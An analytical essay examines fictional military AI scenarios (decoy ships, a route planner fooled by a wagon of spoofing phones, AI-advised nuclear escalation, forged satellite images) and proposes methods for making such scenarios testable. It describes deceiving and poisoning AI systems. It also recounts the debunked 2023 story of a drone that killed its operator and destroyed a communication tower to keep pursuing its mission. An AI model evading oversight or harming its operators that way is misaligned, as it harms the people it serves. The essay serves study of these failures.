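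The destroyer was a hollow hull towed by an unmanned boat. It carried repeaters that played recorded radio traffic, heaters that imitated a gas turbine and reflectors that enlarged its radar echo. The hulk closely resembles the good decoy in the last section's ship example. The feed also showed an active sonar, but nothing on Phelps's equipment list would produce one. Either the list is incomplete or an acoustic check might have exposed the hulk. The submarine's crew were preparing to make that check, and the signal they sent beforehand gave away their position. This is a problem for Tangredi's advice to add sensors, because using a sensor can do more harm than good if it or its operators have to transmit.

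The Chinese planners clearly deceive the American staff. It is harder to say whether they also deceive an American AI system. Phelps never describes the command suite identifying the ship, scoring its confidence or recommending a strike, so the suite could be a sophisticated recogniser or little more than a display. Phelps describes the work of only one AI system, the Chinese network, which works perfectly.

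As written, this scenario is hardly an AI failure. One more sentence could make it one, for example by saying that the suite labelled the hulk a destroyer with 97 per cent confidence and put it at the top of the target list. Phelps, a Special Forces major, didn't need that detail because he was arguing that commanders of brigades, battalions and companies should plan their own deceptions, and that argument doesn't depend on whether a person or a program misidentified the ship.

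Without the hulk, the headquarters would have stayed silent and survived the day. But a real crippled destroyer would have tempted the staff into sending the same burst, and the same satellites would have picked it up. The decoy let the Chinese choose when the Americans revealed themselves, but the underlying weakness was that the Americans couldn't order a strike without revealing themselves. Pikner's plan for 2035 exploits the same weakness in an opponent, using American decoys to get it to switch on its radars.

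### The wagon of phones

Liptak, in *Deficiency Agent*, a short story from January 2026, follows a platoon of US Marines who take directions from TION (Tactical Intelligence Optimization and Navigation). This software merges satellite images, intercepted messages, camera footage and reports into routes and tactical advice. The narrator, Specialist Parker, rides with the platoon to catch any strange instructions. Some Marines call people in that job "deficiencies" because they slow things down. The plot runs as follows:

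1. TION sends a six-vehicle supply convoy on a long detour over roads the Marines haven't used recently. Parker asks why and gets no useful answer. Lieutenant Jacobs, who arrived only days ago, decides to trust the system.
2. The detour passes through a village. TION picks up heavy phone activity on the road ahead, reports a traffic jam and proposes a way round through side streets. Jacobs accepts.
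3. Parker finds this odd, because people aren't usually out at that hour, and launches a small drone to look at the original route. The street is almost empty. A child is pulling a wagon full of old phones, which run a script that imitates calls, texts and map use.
4. Jacobs orders the convoy to stop, but it is already in a narrow street. Militants open fire, and a Marine named Mann takes a bullet through the leg.
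5. TION pinpoints the gunmen and finds a way out that they haven't covered. It then directs the convoy back to the detour, apparently because it has calculated that Mann will die anyway. Jacobs refuses to drive on until an aircraft comes for him.
6. Jacobs and Parker follow the detour to see where it leads. They find a secret sensor tower with a jammed wiper and a dusty lens. Parker cleans the lens, and TION clears the convoy to finish its delivery.

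TION fails in two separate ways here. It planned the detour before the convoy left its base because of a dirty lens, and later turned the convoy into the side streets because of the phones. *The Algorithmic Fog of War*, Rondeaux's commentary published alongside the story, partly merges the two failures. In its summary, the convoy drives into an ambush and its members discover hours later that TION rerouted them to clean a lens. That is true of the detour, but the phones caused the rerouting that put them in front of the gunmen, as Rondeaux's later discussion of the wagon makes clear.

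Without the phones, the convoy would probably have driven down the main street, cleaned the lens and arrived late. Without the dirty lens, it would have used its normal road and never entered the village. The ambush needed both, but the wasted journey could have happened without anyone deceiving the system. Liptak doesn't explain how the militants learned that a convoy was coming down an unusual road early enough to load a wagon and position gunmen. The cheap sensors and tiny drones they scatter around the region could have warned them.

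The story's origin may explain why the deception is only part of it. In *Read my new short story, "Deficiency Agent"*, Liptak traces the idea to a drive home from Pennsylvania during which Google Maps kept steering the car back into a traffic jam, then onto routes that added hours. The app was choosing the route it rated most efficient, and the people in the car could see more than it could, but nobody was deceiving it. Liptak seems to have added the militants after starting with the idea of a machine with an unhelpful objective.

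The ambush is the clearest case of a deceived AI system among the five scenarios. TION correctly detected transmitting phones, but it inferred a crowd of people from them without a picture to confirm it. The militants had worked out that TION would route a convoy around a busy street, so they supplied false evidence of one. Rondeaux points out that an attacker only has to learn which patterns trigger a response, whereas the operators need to know why the system responds and whether its data are reliable.

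Jacobs makes the ambush easier by accepting the new route before anyone has checked it. He could wait at the turning while Parker's drone flies ahead. Stopping in an unfriendly village has its own dangers, but he doesn't weigh them. His school teaches officers to trust the equipment, so he taps the screen to accept the route.

Rondeaux thinks the Marines' whole arrangement is at fault. They require Parker to supervise TION but give Parker no authority. Afterwards nobody is clearly responsible, because Jacobs followed protocol and the software worked as designed. Rondeaux recommends giving such supervisors authority and teaching officers when to overrule a system. Both changes would probably have helped Mann.

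The essay also contends, less convincingly, that better engineering can't solve the problem. A rule against rerouting a convoy on phone data alone would have defeated the wagon deception. Even the mystery of the lens is partly due to ordinary secrecy. Rondeaux blames a system that can't explain how it ranks its objectives, but TION does eventually report that the tower is a top priority and that its mission is too classified to discuss. With a map label reading "maintenance stop, details classified", Jacobs would have known enough to ask whether the errand could wait.

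### The 2030 flash war

Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, imagines a nuclear war over Taiwan that lasts no more than about two hours. The paradox is the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war but make smaller conflicts more likely. On the dominant interpretation, the nuclear stalemate also keeps those conflicts from escalating. Johnson, a strategic studies scholar at the University of Aberdeen, wrote the story to show how one might escalate anyway.

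Both sides have rushed an advisory system into service with testing incomplete. The American one is the Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS), whose designers meant it for non-lethal matters such as logistics and energy management. China's is the Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS). On the morning of the war, events run as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with a Chinese unmanned vessel on a reconnaissance mission in Taiwan's waters and sinks it. |
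| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations make the crisis worse. It passes the threshold at which Beijing had decided in advance to act. |
| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions hit American and Taiwanese military systems. China's automated military logistics start up, and its mobile nuclear launchers begin to move. |
| 07:20 | SPRS reports a significant threat and recommends a strong show of force. |
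| 07:25 | The White House authorises an autonomous strategic bomber to fly over the Taiwan Straits. |
| 07:35 | SIAS reports more communication between the US Indo-Pacific Command and the Pentagon. |
| 07:40 | SIAS raises its assessment of the threat of an American first strike. |
| 07:45 | SIAS advises a limited conventional strike on American assets such as Guam. |
| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders authorise the strike. |
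| 07:55 | SPRS warns Washington of the coming attack and recommends a limited nuclear response. |

A nuclear exchange follows and kills millions. The nuclear recommendation comes only 85 minutes after the collision. In the two cases where Johnson gives times for both the advice and the decision, the leaders take five minutes to approve the advice.

Johnson has the two governments authorise the exchange on 12 December 2030 but dates the timeline 14 June. Read literally, this gives the leaders almost six months between the 07:55 warning and their decision, although the plot depends on their having minutes. The error goes back to Johnson (2022), *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, which told nearly the same story with the same two days in 2025. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Arms Control Today's review of Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb*, gives June. December fits the plot better, because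 the advances that lead both sides to field their systems arrive only late in the year. Anyone who turned the story into a wargame would have to pick one date.

In Johnson's scenario, deepfakes and false-flag operations (actions staged to look like someone else's) inflame the crisis at 06:50, but they don't fool SPRS or SIAS, because neither system ever takes one in as data. Johnson never identifies who was behind them. Most of what the systems do react to seems to be real. The launchers had moved, and the American headquarters were communicating more with each other.

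SIAS wrongly treats American officers' calls to the Pentagon as a sign of attack. The officers would also have called if they were frightened, confused or arranging the bomber flight that the White House had approved ten minutes earlier. At 07:55 SPRS is right that an attack is coming, but it recommends nuclear weapons in reply to a conventional strike, a decision well outside logistics. Humans authorise every escalation, and the investigators in the story find it reassuring that neither side used fully autonomous weapons.

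Without the deepfakes, the boats would still have collided, but the crisis might have stayed below Beijing's threshold or crossed it a little later. Johnson writes only that the deception "exacerbated" events, so either is possible. After 07:15 the escalation needs no further deception. In a footnote, Johnson suggests an alternative in which commanders gain time to deliberate and avert the war, which makes speed look like the more important cause. The Arms Control Today reviewer also read the story as a warning more about complexity than deception. On that reading, AI can make an escalation incomprehensible to the people in charge without controlling any nuclear weapons.

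Like the reader, the investigators can't tell whether someone deceived a system or it drew a bad conclusion by itself, because nobody was able to keep adequate logs and the systems' designers can't explain every step.

### Starfire, the control case

*GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (Johnson, 2026) offers a rough control for the flash war scenario. It describes another Taiwan crisis with rival advisory systems, but there are no deepfakes, no false flags and no deceiver.

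In 2028, an American carrier group moves closer to Taiwan after a series of Chinese military drills. Starfire, a generative AI system at the American headquarters, estimates an 82 per cent probability that China will strike Guam or Okinawa with missiles within 96 hours. It illustrates the warning with projected missile paths and simulated Chinese decisions. An intelligence officer, Colonel Ryan, objects that the drills could be a show of force. Another officer adds that the system has been wrong before and that diplomatic channels are still open. Admiral Lewis replies that they can't risk another Pearl Harbor.

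The Americans raise their alert level and disperse nuclear-capable aircraft. Chinese commanders, watching through their own AI system, take this as preparation for a strike on their leadership. Their system puts the probability of an American attack within 48 hours at 91 per cent. China mobilises its missile brigades, and Starfire raises its estimate to 95 per cent. The story ends with both sides on alert and no missile fired.

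Starfire's two numbers show where it goes wrong. A probability of 82 per cent is odds of about 4.6 to 1, and 95 per cent is odds of 19 to 1. By Bayes' rule, Starfire must have treated the Chinese mobilisation as about 4.2 times as probable if China was planning to attack as it was if China wasn't. That might be reasonable if the mobilisation had come out of nowhere. But it came after an American alert, and a China that merely feared an attack would have mobilised too. Suppose that after such an alert, a China that plans to strike mobilises with probability 0.9 and a China that is only afraid does so with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, and the odds become

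4.6 × 1.125 ≈ 5.1 to 1.

That is a probability of 84 per cent. Most of the rise to 95 comes from treating China's response to the American alert as independent evidence of China's plans. The system became overconfident even though every input may have been accurate.

The 95 per cent could still be a good forecast, because a frightened government with its missiles ready may well be more likely to fire than it was a day earlier. In that case Starfire's warning would have helped cause the attack it predicted, and anyone who checked only its forecasting record would find no fault.

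Johnson describes the Americans as acting under extreme time pressure, but the warning gave them up to four days. Lewis could have spent one of those days asking Beijing about the drills, or asking the engineers which inputs had produced the 82 per cent figure. The Americans hurry because of a countdown clock on the screen and the admiral's fear of having to explain the loss of Guam to Congress.

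A companion scenario in the same article, set in 2029, has no deceiver either. An Indian system interprets Pakistani fuel convoys and road closures as preparation for nuclear signalling. An analyst points out that the convoys match an annual exercise and that nobody has fitted any warheads. The ministers raise the alert despite this specific evidence, and Pakistan's system interprets the alert as a sign of attack.

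Starfire has weaknesses as a control. It ends before a war, while the flash war ends in a nuclear exchange, but this difference can't be attributed to the deepfakes because an author can end a story anywhere. Johnson also wrote both 2026 scenarios with help from ChatGPT and other language models, partly to see how such models portray a nuclear crisis, and acknowledges criticism that the models favour escalation. Still, Starfire shows that the central mechanism of the flash war, in which each system treats the other side's precautions as a threat, makes sense without deception.

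### The forged satellite images

The last scenario, only a few sentences long, comes from *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse. It shows how fake images could achieve the classic aims of military tactics. An attacker breaks into the supply chain through which an opponent buys commercial satellite images and covertly adds AI-generated ones, which the opponent has no good way to verify. The opponent's analysts then underestimate enemy troop numbers in an area, for example, and its commanders send forces there and lose many of them. If this continues long enough, the bad decisions lead to internal friction and investigations, and the army loses the initiative.

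Parts of this were already feasible when Meier wrote. Researchers had generated satellite images of Scotland from map data, and a method called Text2Earth could produce images of anywhere on the globe and add infrastructure or geographical features to them. Meier also cites experiments in which people trying to tell synthetic images from real ones misjudged about 39 per cent and about 50 per cent of them. Those experiments used images such as ordinary photographs and human faces, though, and a trained analyst looking at an airfield might do better. Generated military vehicles also tended to have mistakes such as the wrong number of axles, but newer generators have probably reduced these.

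In this scenario the deceiver uses AI, and Meier doesn't mention the victim using any. The failure would not occur without the forgeries. The people who err are the analysts, or whoever decided to buy images without a way to authenticate them.

AI isn't strictly necessary for the deception either. An intruder with the same access could substitute last month's genuine images or edit out a few tanks by hand. According to Meier, the advantages of generated images are speed, flexibility and scale, which matter if the attacker has to keep up a consistent false picture for weeks. That would be difficult because the victim could compare the images with a second supplier's or send a drone to look, and the attacker would have to corrupt those sources too.

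The scenario involves a deceived AI system if the victim uses a recogniser to count vehicles in the images. The recogniser might count the fake vehicles perfectly, and its report would still be wrong. But forgeries that fool a person may not fool a recogniser. Meier reviews studies in which recognisers trained on synthetic images did worse than those trained on real ones, which suggests that generated images differ from photographs in ways that affect recognisers. An attacker would therefore have to test the forgeries on a similar recogniser first.

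### Deception, delegation and haste

The table sets the five scenarios side by side.

| Scenario | Who deceives whom | What goes wrong | What people do | Without the deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed hulk | Chinese planners deceive an American headquarters | The staff take a hulk for a destroyer; their software's part is unclear | Break radio silence to order a strike | No losses that day, but a real target could have prompted the same signals |
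| Wagon of phones | Militants deceive TION | TION infers a crowd from phone signals | Accept the new route before checking it | No ambush, but still a detour to clean a lens |
| Flash war | Unnamed actors inflame the crisis; their target is unclear | SIAS mistakes consultation for an attack; SPRS recommends nuclear weapons | Approve advice within five minutes | Unclear |
| Starfire | Nobody | Each system treats the other side's precautions as preparation for attack | Dismiss the doubters and raise the alert | No change, since there is none to remove |
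| Forged satellite images | An intruder deceives an army's analysts | Nobody authenticates the images | Make a series of decisions on false information | No failure |

Deception is a necessary cause of the losses in three of the five scenarios (the hulk, the phones and the forged images) and might be one in the flash war. Delegation, meaning adopting a system's recommendation without judging it independently, is a necessary cause in the ambush, the flash war and Starfire. So is haste, if that means acting before making an available check. Haste may also have contributed to the loss of the headquarters, but more time would have helped only if the staff could have examined the hulk without transmitting.

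The counts add up to more than five because one disaster can depend on several causes. Mann's leg would not have been injured if the phones had been absent, if Jacobs had questioned TION's advice, or if the convoy had waited for the drone.

Only the ambush clearly involves a deceived AI system. That is surprisingly few, given that all five scenarios combine AI with military deception or misjudgement. But five stories, two of them by the same author, are far too few to show how common such failures are in the genre, let alone in war. Authors also decide whether a deception works. In a second scenario from Johnson's 2024 article, an American aircraft carrier releases decoys to divert a swarm of Chinese torpedo drones, and the swarm cripples the carrier anyway.

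The differences matter when deciding what to fix. A perfect detector of decoys and forgeries would have protected the American headquarters from the hulk, kept the convoy on the main street and exposed the satellite images. It might have calmed the flash war in its first twenty minutes. It would not have helped Admiral Lewis, who had accurate data and four days to think.

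## How to build a scenario that can be checked

Several of the five scenarios leave out a fact that the outcome depends on. Phelps lists no equipment that would imitate a sonar, and Liptak doesn't explain how the militants knew a convoy was coming. Without such facts, an engineer can't compare the scenario with a real system, though a reader can still enjoy the story. Authors can avoid most of these gaps by answering a few questions before they write the plot.

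### Complaints about novels of war with China

Longer works have similar gaps. Jacobsen, in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, reviews three novels about a war between the United States and China: *Ghost Fleet*, *2034* (2021) by James Stavridis and Elliot Ackerman, and *White Sun War* (2023) by Mick Ryan. Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel, finds something to admire in each, but has several complaints:

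- All three are to some degree centred on the United States.
- New technology works like magic. Hacking and autonomous machines achieve effects far beyond what Jacobsen expects of real systems in the near future.
- None of the authors gives the war a sensible strategic logic, including a believable way for it to end.
- Each therefore relies on a sudden rescue. An electromagnetic gun turns a key battle in *Ghost Fleet*, a third country intervenes in *2034*, and the Americans in *White Sun War* reveal capabilities that they had held back.

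The opponents are also too convenient. The Chinese plan that opens *2034* is intricate, spans the globe and is "curiously free of friction". In *Ghost Fleet*, a vague "Directorate" has replaced the Chinese Communist Party, so the story needs no account of what the real party wants. These faults matter even more in a story about deception, where the opponent's plan is most of the plot.

Jacobsen argues that fiction writers who hope to influence policy should accept the same scrutiny as nonfiction writers, even if they never claimed to predict anything, because fiction "smuggles in assumptions". That seems right, although the judgement about what real systems will soon be able to do is itself a forecast from 2023 and needs rechecking. Liptak, in *Looking for future wars*, called the review excellent. The wagon of phones does avoid magical technology.

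### Johnson's tests and whether they work

Johnson, citing Jacobsen's review, concedes that fictional scenarios use "non-falsifiable hypotheses", claims that no observation could disprove. The example given is that writers rarely consider how a war would end. That is a separate fault, because a story with a carefully planned ending can be just as hard to refute.

Johnson then sets out tests and benchmarks for a sound scenario. The table applies them to Johnson's own flash war.

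| Requirement | What it rules out | How the flash war does |
|---|---|---|
| The technology and its use are technically, politically and operationally feasible | Magical machines, and real ones that nobody would use in the way described | Partly meets it; the leaders' reasons for taking nuclear advice from a logistics program are thin |
| The author considers alternative outcomes and unlikely "wild-card" events | A plot with only one possible ending | Barely meets it; one footnote sketches an alternative and pleads lack of space |
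| Earlier decisions constrain later ones (path dependency) | Characters who can undo any choice when the plot needs it | Meets it; Beijing is committed by a threshold it set in advance |
| The author states the underlying assumptions and accounts for them | Hidden premises | Partly meets it; the four listed assumptions cover politics and deployment, but not how the systems weigh evidence |
| Causes and mechanisms are well defined and consistent | "Tensions rose, and then war came" | Mostly meets it, except for the effect of the deepfakes |
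| Hypotheses are falsifiable and go beyond "all other things being equal" | Claims that survive any result | Fails it |

The last failure is the most serious. Johnson hypothesises that integrating AI-enabled weapons with nuclear systems makes an unintended nuclear detonation more likely, "all things being equal". The hypothesis for the article's second scenario has the same qualification. If a crisis between two countries with such systems ended peacefully, a supporter could always reply that other things had not been equal.

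Nobody has data on nuclear wars between countries with AI advisers, so deleting the phrase wouldn't make the claim testable. A narrower claim would be. For example, Johnson could have proposed that an advisory system will raise its estimate of the likelihood of a first strike when the only new evidence is more communication between two headquarters. Anyone with such a system could test this, and if the estimate didn't change, the 07:40 step in the timeline would need another explanation. Following the benchmarks can therefore make individual steps in a story falsifiable, but not the story as a whole.

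### Rules from counterfactual history

Political scientists faced a similar problem with the past, since nobody can rerun the First World War without the assassination at Sarajevo. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such counterfactuals in 1996, which University of Turku's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) lists and criticises. They adapt fairly easily to stories about deceived machines:

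1. *Clarity.* The author specifies the cause and the effect, and changes one cause at a time. This excludes a story in which opponents deceive a system, hack it and cut its power in the same hour.
2. *Logical consistency*, or *cotenability*. The principles that connect cause to effect must be compatible with each other and with the starting assumption. This excludes a machine that is brilliant in one scene and stupid in the next for no reason.
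3. *Historical consistency.* The author changes as few well-established facts as possible, which excludes giving Napoleon missiles. A story set in the future has no record to preserve, but its author can still keep departures from the present to a minimum.
4. *Theoretical consistency.* The links agree with established theory. A cold sheet of plywood can't fool a heat camera into seeing a running engine.
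5. *Statistical consistency.* The links agree with known frequencies. If officers in trials reject half of a system's bad recommendations, a plot in which twenty officers in a row accept them needs an explanation.
6. *Projectability.* The connecting principles have consequences that someone can test elsewhere, which excludes a weakness that exists only in the story.

The TION scenario has trouble with cotenability because its assumptions are hard to reconcile. Liptak describes a system that tracks where the villagers are, can write a short biography of each and monitors members of the local militias. It should therefore detect a crowd of phones that match nobody in its records. The militants could copy the identities of real villagers' phones, but then those villagers would appear to be in two places at once. A sentence explaining that TION estimates traffic without checking its files on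 residents would fix the inconsistency and identify a specific design flaw.

Even when a scenario follows the clarity rule, its outcome can depend on why the changed condition came about. The University of Turku essay considers whether its author would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If the oatmeal was missing because nobody had gone shopping, there was probably no bread either. If the children had eaten it, the bread would still be there. Likewise, the phones could be absent because the militants never heard about the convoy, in which case there would be no gunmen. Or the batteries could be flat, with the gunmen already waiting in the side street. The second version is the better comparison because it isolates the effect of the phones.

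The essay also doubts that projectability can do much for history. When a prediction fails, either the general principle or some other assumption used to derive the prediction may be wrong, and historians can rarely run an experiment to find out which. Scenarios about software are easier to test because an engineer can run the same program on the same inputs a thousand times, then change one input and see what happens, although the behaviour of the people in the scenario is harder to test this way.

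### Naming the machine

If a scenario refers only to "the AI", its author can make the system as well informed as one that merges every source, yet as easy to deceive as one that uses a single sensor. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military systems from target recommendation to aerial refuelling and argues that criticisms of one type need not apply to another. A face-recognition system may misidentify people, and may do so more often for some ethnic groups. Software that summarises intercepted radio traffic may instead flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. The method of deception would also differ, since fooling the face-recognition system would require a disguise and fooling the summarisation software would require scripted radio messages.

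The effort needed to poison a system also depends on the kind of system. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned examples compromised a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. An author could use that figure in a story about a chatbot that drafts orders, but not to estimate how many false radar returns would corrupt a ship recogniser.

Some weaknesses do carry over from one kind of system to another. The same survey notes that swarms share all the problems of individual autonomous weapons, and that a system for analysing intelligence can make the same mistake as one that recommends targets, with less serious consequences. It is therefore best to name the component that fails and what people use it for. In the wagon story, the component estimates road traffic from phone signals, and a route planner uses that estimate to direct a convoy. Naming only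 "TION" would be too broad, because other parts of it find the gunmen within seconds.

### Describing the deceiver

The deceiver needs an equally specific description, which should cover at least the following:

- **Knowledge.** The deceiver may have stolen the design documents or only watched from outside. Liptak's militants could have read press coverage of TION's purpose, but its exact functions are classified. They would have to work out its triggers by observation and testing, as Rondeaux suggests.
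- **Cost.** Old phones are cheap, but the militants also risk their gunmen, and a failed attempt may give the trick away.
- **Feedback.** Militants beside the road can see within minutes whether a convoy has turned. Someone who poisons training data may wait years and never find out whether it worked.
- **The defender's reply.** The author should decide what the defender would notice, how soon, and what would change as a result.

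Unless a scenario limits what the attackers know and which inputs they control, the system's failure is trivial. If the militants know everything about TION and can effortlessly control all its inputs, they can show it exactly what it would receive if the street were full. TION can't tell the difference, so if it correctly avoids real crowds, it must also avoid this imaginary one. Any better system that avoids crowds would do the same, so the scenario can't be used to choose between designs. It becomes informative only when there is something the militants can't fake, such as the view from a drone.

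A defender who never reacts makes the story unfair in another way. Suppose each attempt at the phone trick has a 5 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, and the militants try it on forty convoys. If the Marines never change anything, the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If the Marines notice the trick and put a stop to it after three attempts, the probability is

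1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

The system is equally vulnerable on any one day in both cases. Most of the 87 per cent comes from the author's decision to keep the Marines passive. An author can also cheat in the other direction by writing a defender who sees through every trick immediately.

### A construction procedure

An author can combine these requirements as follows:

1. Name the type of system, the component that will fail, its task and the people who act on its output.
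2. Describe an ordinary day without a deceiver. If the system would fail anyway, the story doesn't need a deception.
3. Give the deceiver a goal, then specify the deceiver's knowledge, costs and feedback.
4. Write the plot as a chain of links in the form "if this happens, that follows". Word each link so that an observation could show it to be wrong.
5. List the assumptions behind each link. Mark whether someone has already observed the effect, someone could test it now, or the author has invented it.
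6. Mark the *branch points*, where a person, a machine or chance could have changed the outcome, and write a sentence or two about what happens on the other branch. The deceiver should have bad luck on at least one of them.
7. Let the defender reply, and let the deceiver respond to that reply.
8. Write a control version with no deceiver. In a short fictional crisis published by the Lowy Institute, a patrol craft's sensors mistake a mechanical shock for a strike, and a system that has paired unrelated data reports 92 per cent confidence. If an honest error like this would produce the same disaster, the deception may be unnecessary.
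9. Find the smallest change that averts the failure.
10. Publish the facts separately from the story. Modern War Institute's *When the Fiction Ends* does something like this for a short story called "Maneuver Under a Lying Sky", drawing out five real-world lessons that begin with Russia's existing campaign against navigation signals. Real details don't guarantee a sound plot, however, so the list should include the inventions as well.

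The order of work matters because an author who chooses a spectacular failure first and designs the AI system afterwards will be tempted to give the system whatever weakness would produce that failure.

### Auditing the wagon of phones

The central trick in Liptak's story has a real precedent. C4ISRNET's *What electronic warfare can learn from a wagon full of smart phones* (2020) describes how the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand phones, all running Google Maps, through the streets of Berlin. After a delay, the map showed a slowdown and then a standstill. Security Affairs noted that attackers could use the method to send vehicles down roads of their choice. CivTAK (2020) reprinted a passage in which C4ISRNET warned that false data could also enter ATAK, an app that soldiers use to track and coordinate movement, and hide a formation or show a team where there is none.

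Weckert's phones sent their own positions to a company that relies on such data. TION intercepts signals itself and can compare them with data from satellites, drones and cameras, so the demonstration supports only the first assumption below. TION is fictional, so "yes" in the table means that an army could run the check on a comparable system.

| Assumption | Can anyone check it now? | How |
|---|---|---|
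| Many phones in one place make a map show heavy traffic | Already shown | Weckert's demonstration |
| A military system infers a crowd from phones despite its other sources | Yes | Give it phone signals together with images of an empty street |
| It doesn't notice that the phones belong to no known resident | Yes | Repeat the test with a register of residents' phones |
| It proposes a detour without first asking for a picture | Yes | Inspect the routing rule, or run it |
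| Outsiders can work out that crowds cause detours | Yes | Show a red team the public descriptions and some past convoys |
| The militants can predict which side streets it will choose | Yes | Compare the red team's guesses with the system's routes |
| The militants learn of the new route in time | Partly | Time the drive and the preparations; the story gives too few distances |
| Overhead drones miss the gunmen | Partly | Hold a field exercise, though the result will vary with the terrain |
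| The officer accepts the detour before seeing the street | Yes | Give officers the same choice in a simulator |
| Militants would choose this plan over a simpler one | No | It depends on decisions in a war that hasn't happened |

Even the last assumption has some support in the story. TION looks for anyone who spends the about ten minutes needed to bury a bomb in the road, so the militants have a reason to try something else. The timing is more doubtful. The militants' small drones switch on when they sense movement, so they might give a warning only after the convoy had set out. The militants' cheap sensors pick up radio traffic and could warn them earlier, but the story doesn't show that this traffic gave away the route. Without early warning of the route, the militants would have to bring the phones and place the gunmen while the convoy was already on its way to the village.

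The plot could have gone differently at several points. Before departure, the operators of the high-altitude drones report no obvious problems, but a closer look at the village might have found the gunmen. At the turning, Jacobs could have waited for Parker's drone. The militants have bad luck when a corner of the blanket over the phones comes loose, and again when their first rocket just misses a supply truck. A hit could have blocked the narrow street and trapped the vehicles behind the truck.

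The smallest change is at the turning:

> The screen shows Jacobs a detour around the traffic. He stops the convoy at the corner and asks Parker for a picture of the road ahead. Two minutes later the drone shows them a girl with a covered wagon and hardly anyone else. Jacobs rejects the detour and drives straight on, so the trucks never reach the gunmen waiting in the side street. The Marines still lose most of the morning because of a dirty lens.

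This version only reverses the order of two things the characters already do. It needs no new equipment and no changes to TION. It also doesn't depend on the loose blanket, because an empty street is enough to disprove a traffic jam. Rondeaux's proposals on authority and training would help in more situations but would require changes well beyond one convoy.

The rewrite adds an assumption, which Marines could check in an afternoon with a stopwatch, that the drone can reach the main road before the stationary trucks become a target. The militants might also adapt by placing their gunmen at the corner, now that a wagon of phones makes convoys stop there. The Marines could respond by sending the drone ahead before they enter the village, as they did with an anti-mine drone on a supply run the week before. To fool the drone as well, the militants would have to fill the street with real cars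 or people, which would cost far more than a wagon of old phones and be much harder to hide from the villagers.

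## What a scenario can and cannot establish

An engineer who ran every check on the phone wagon would know which of Liptak's assumptions hold for a real route planner, but someone who has only read the story knows much less. When that reader says "this could happen", they might mean that the plot makes sense, that the Marines' own software has the weakness, or that convoys should expect an ambush this year, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

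### Four claims about a failure

A failure is *conceivable* if someone can describe it without contradiction. It is *possible for a given system* if a real opponent could cause it in that system as its operators actually use it. It is *likely* if it will probably happen at least once in a stated period. It is *frequent* if it happens on a large share of the occasions when it could.

| Claim | Applied to the phone wagon | What would support it |
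|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | Militants could fool some route planner with old phones | A consistent story |
| Possible for a given system | They could fool the planner that this battalion uses | A realistic test of that planner, or a past failure |
| Likely | They will fool it at least once this year | The test results, plus estimates of how often and how well the militants will try |
| Frequent | They fool it on one convoy in ten | A count of convoys and failures |

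People often run the last two together. Suppose the trick works on one convoy in a thousand, independently of the others, and the Marines send out 2,000 convoys a year. The probability of at least one ambush in the year is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

A failure that 99.9 per cent of convoys never experience is still likely to happen if enough convoys run. An advisory system might misjudge the other side in nine nuclear crises out of ten, but that failure would still be unlikely this year if a nuclear crisis is unlikely.

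### From a coherent story to a weak system

An author who wants to move from "this story is coherent" to "this system can fail like that" needs an argument along these lines:

1. No step in the story contradicts another.
2. Anything that someone can describe without contradiction is conceivable, so the failure is conceivable.
3. The real system resembles the fictional one in every respect that the failure depends on.
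4. A real opponent has the knowledge and equipment to produce the inputs in the story.
5. The people who use the real system would respond as the characters do.
6. Therefore the real system can fail in this way.

A careful reader can check that a scenario's plot is consistent. Claims about the real system, opponent and staff need evidence from outside the story. The author can't provide that evidence by adding detail, because the AI system in the story is also invented.

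Phelps's war story provides no evidence about how any real command suite would classify a towed hulk. Readers may miss this because the story includes real names, such as the 25th Infantry Division and the submarine USS Charlotte, and so they may assume that its "AI-enabled mission command suite" is real too.

A coherent scenario can refute an argument even if its events are unlikely and never happen. Suppose a manufacturer says that decoys can't cause a disaster because a human approves every recommendation. In the river story, a commander approves a recommendation based on decoys and loses the crossing. Logicians call such a case a *countermodel*, meaning a consistent situation in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. The manufacturer's system may still be safe, but the manufacturer has to add a premise that can be tested, such as that commanders reject most bad recommendations.

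### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023, newspapers and websites around the world reported a thought experiment as a test result. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had spoken in May at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary of the talk, reprinted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, described "one simulated test" of an AI-enabled drone ordered to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. In the story, the drone killed its operator for getting in the way of its mission. As PolitiFact recounts, the trainers then taught the drone not to kill the operator, and it began destroying the communication tower the operator used.

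The claim spread quickly, partly through a screenshot of the summary on Twitter. An early report, The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, later carried a correction. The story broke on a Thursday, according to the South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator*, and by the next day, 2 June, the society had added a note in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. The "simulation" was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

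The words "simulated test" made a conceivable failure look like one that a particular system had shown. Readers could not have told from the plot that there was no test, because the plot would have been the same either way. A reporter would have found out by asking for any of the facts that the story lacked and a real test would have provided, such as which program controlled the drone, what its trainers rewarded, how many times they ran the simulation and in how many runs the drone attacked the operator.

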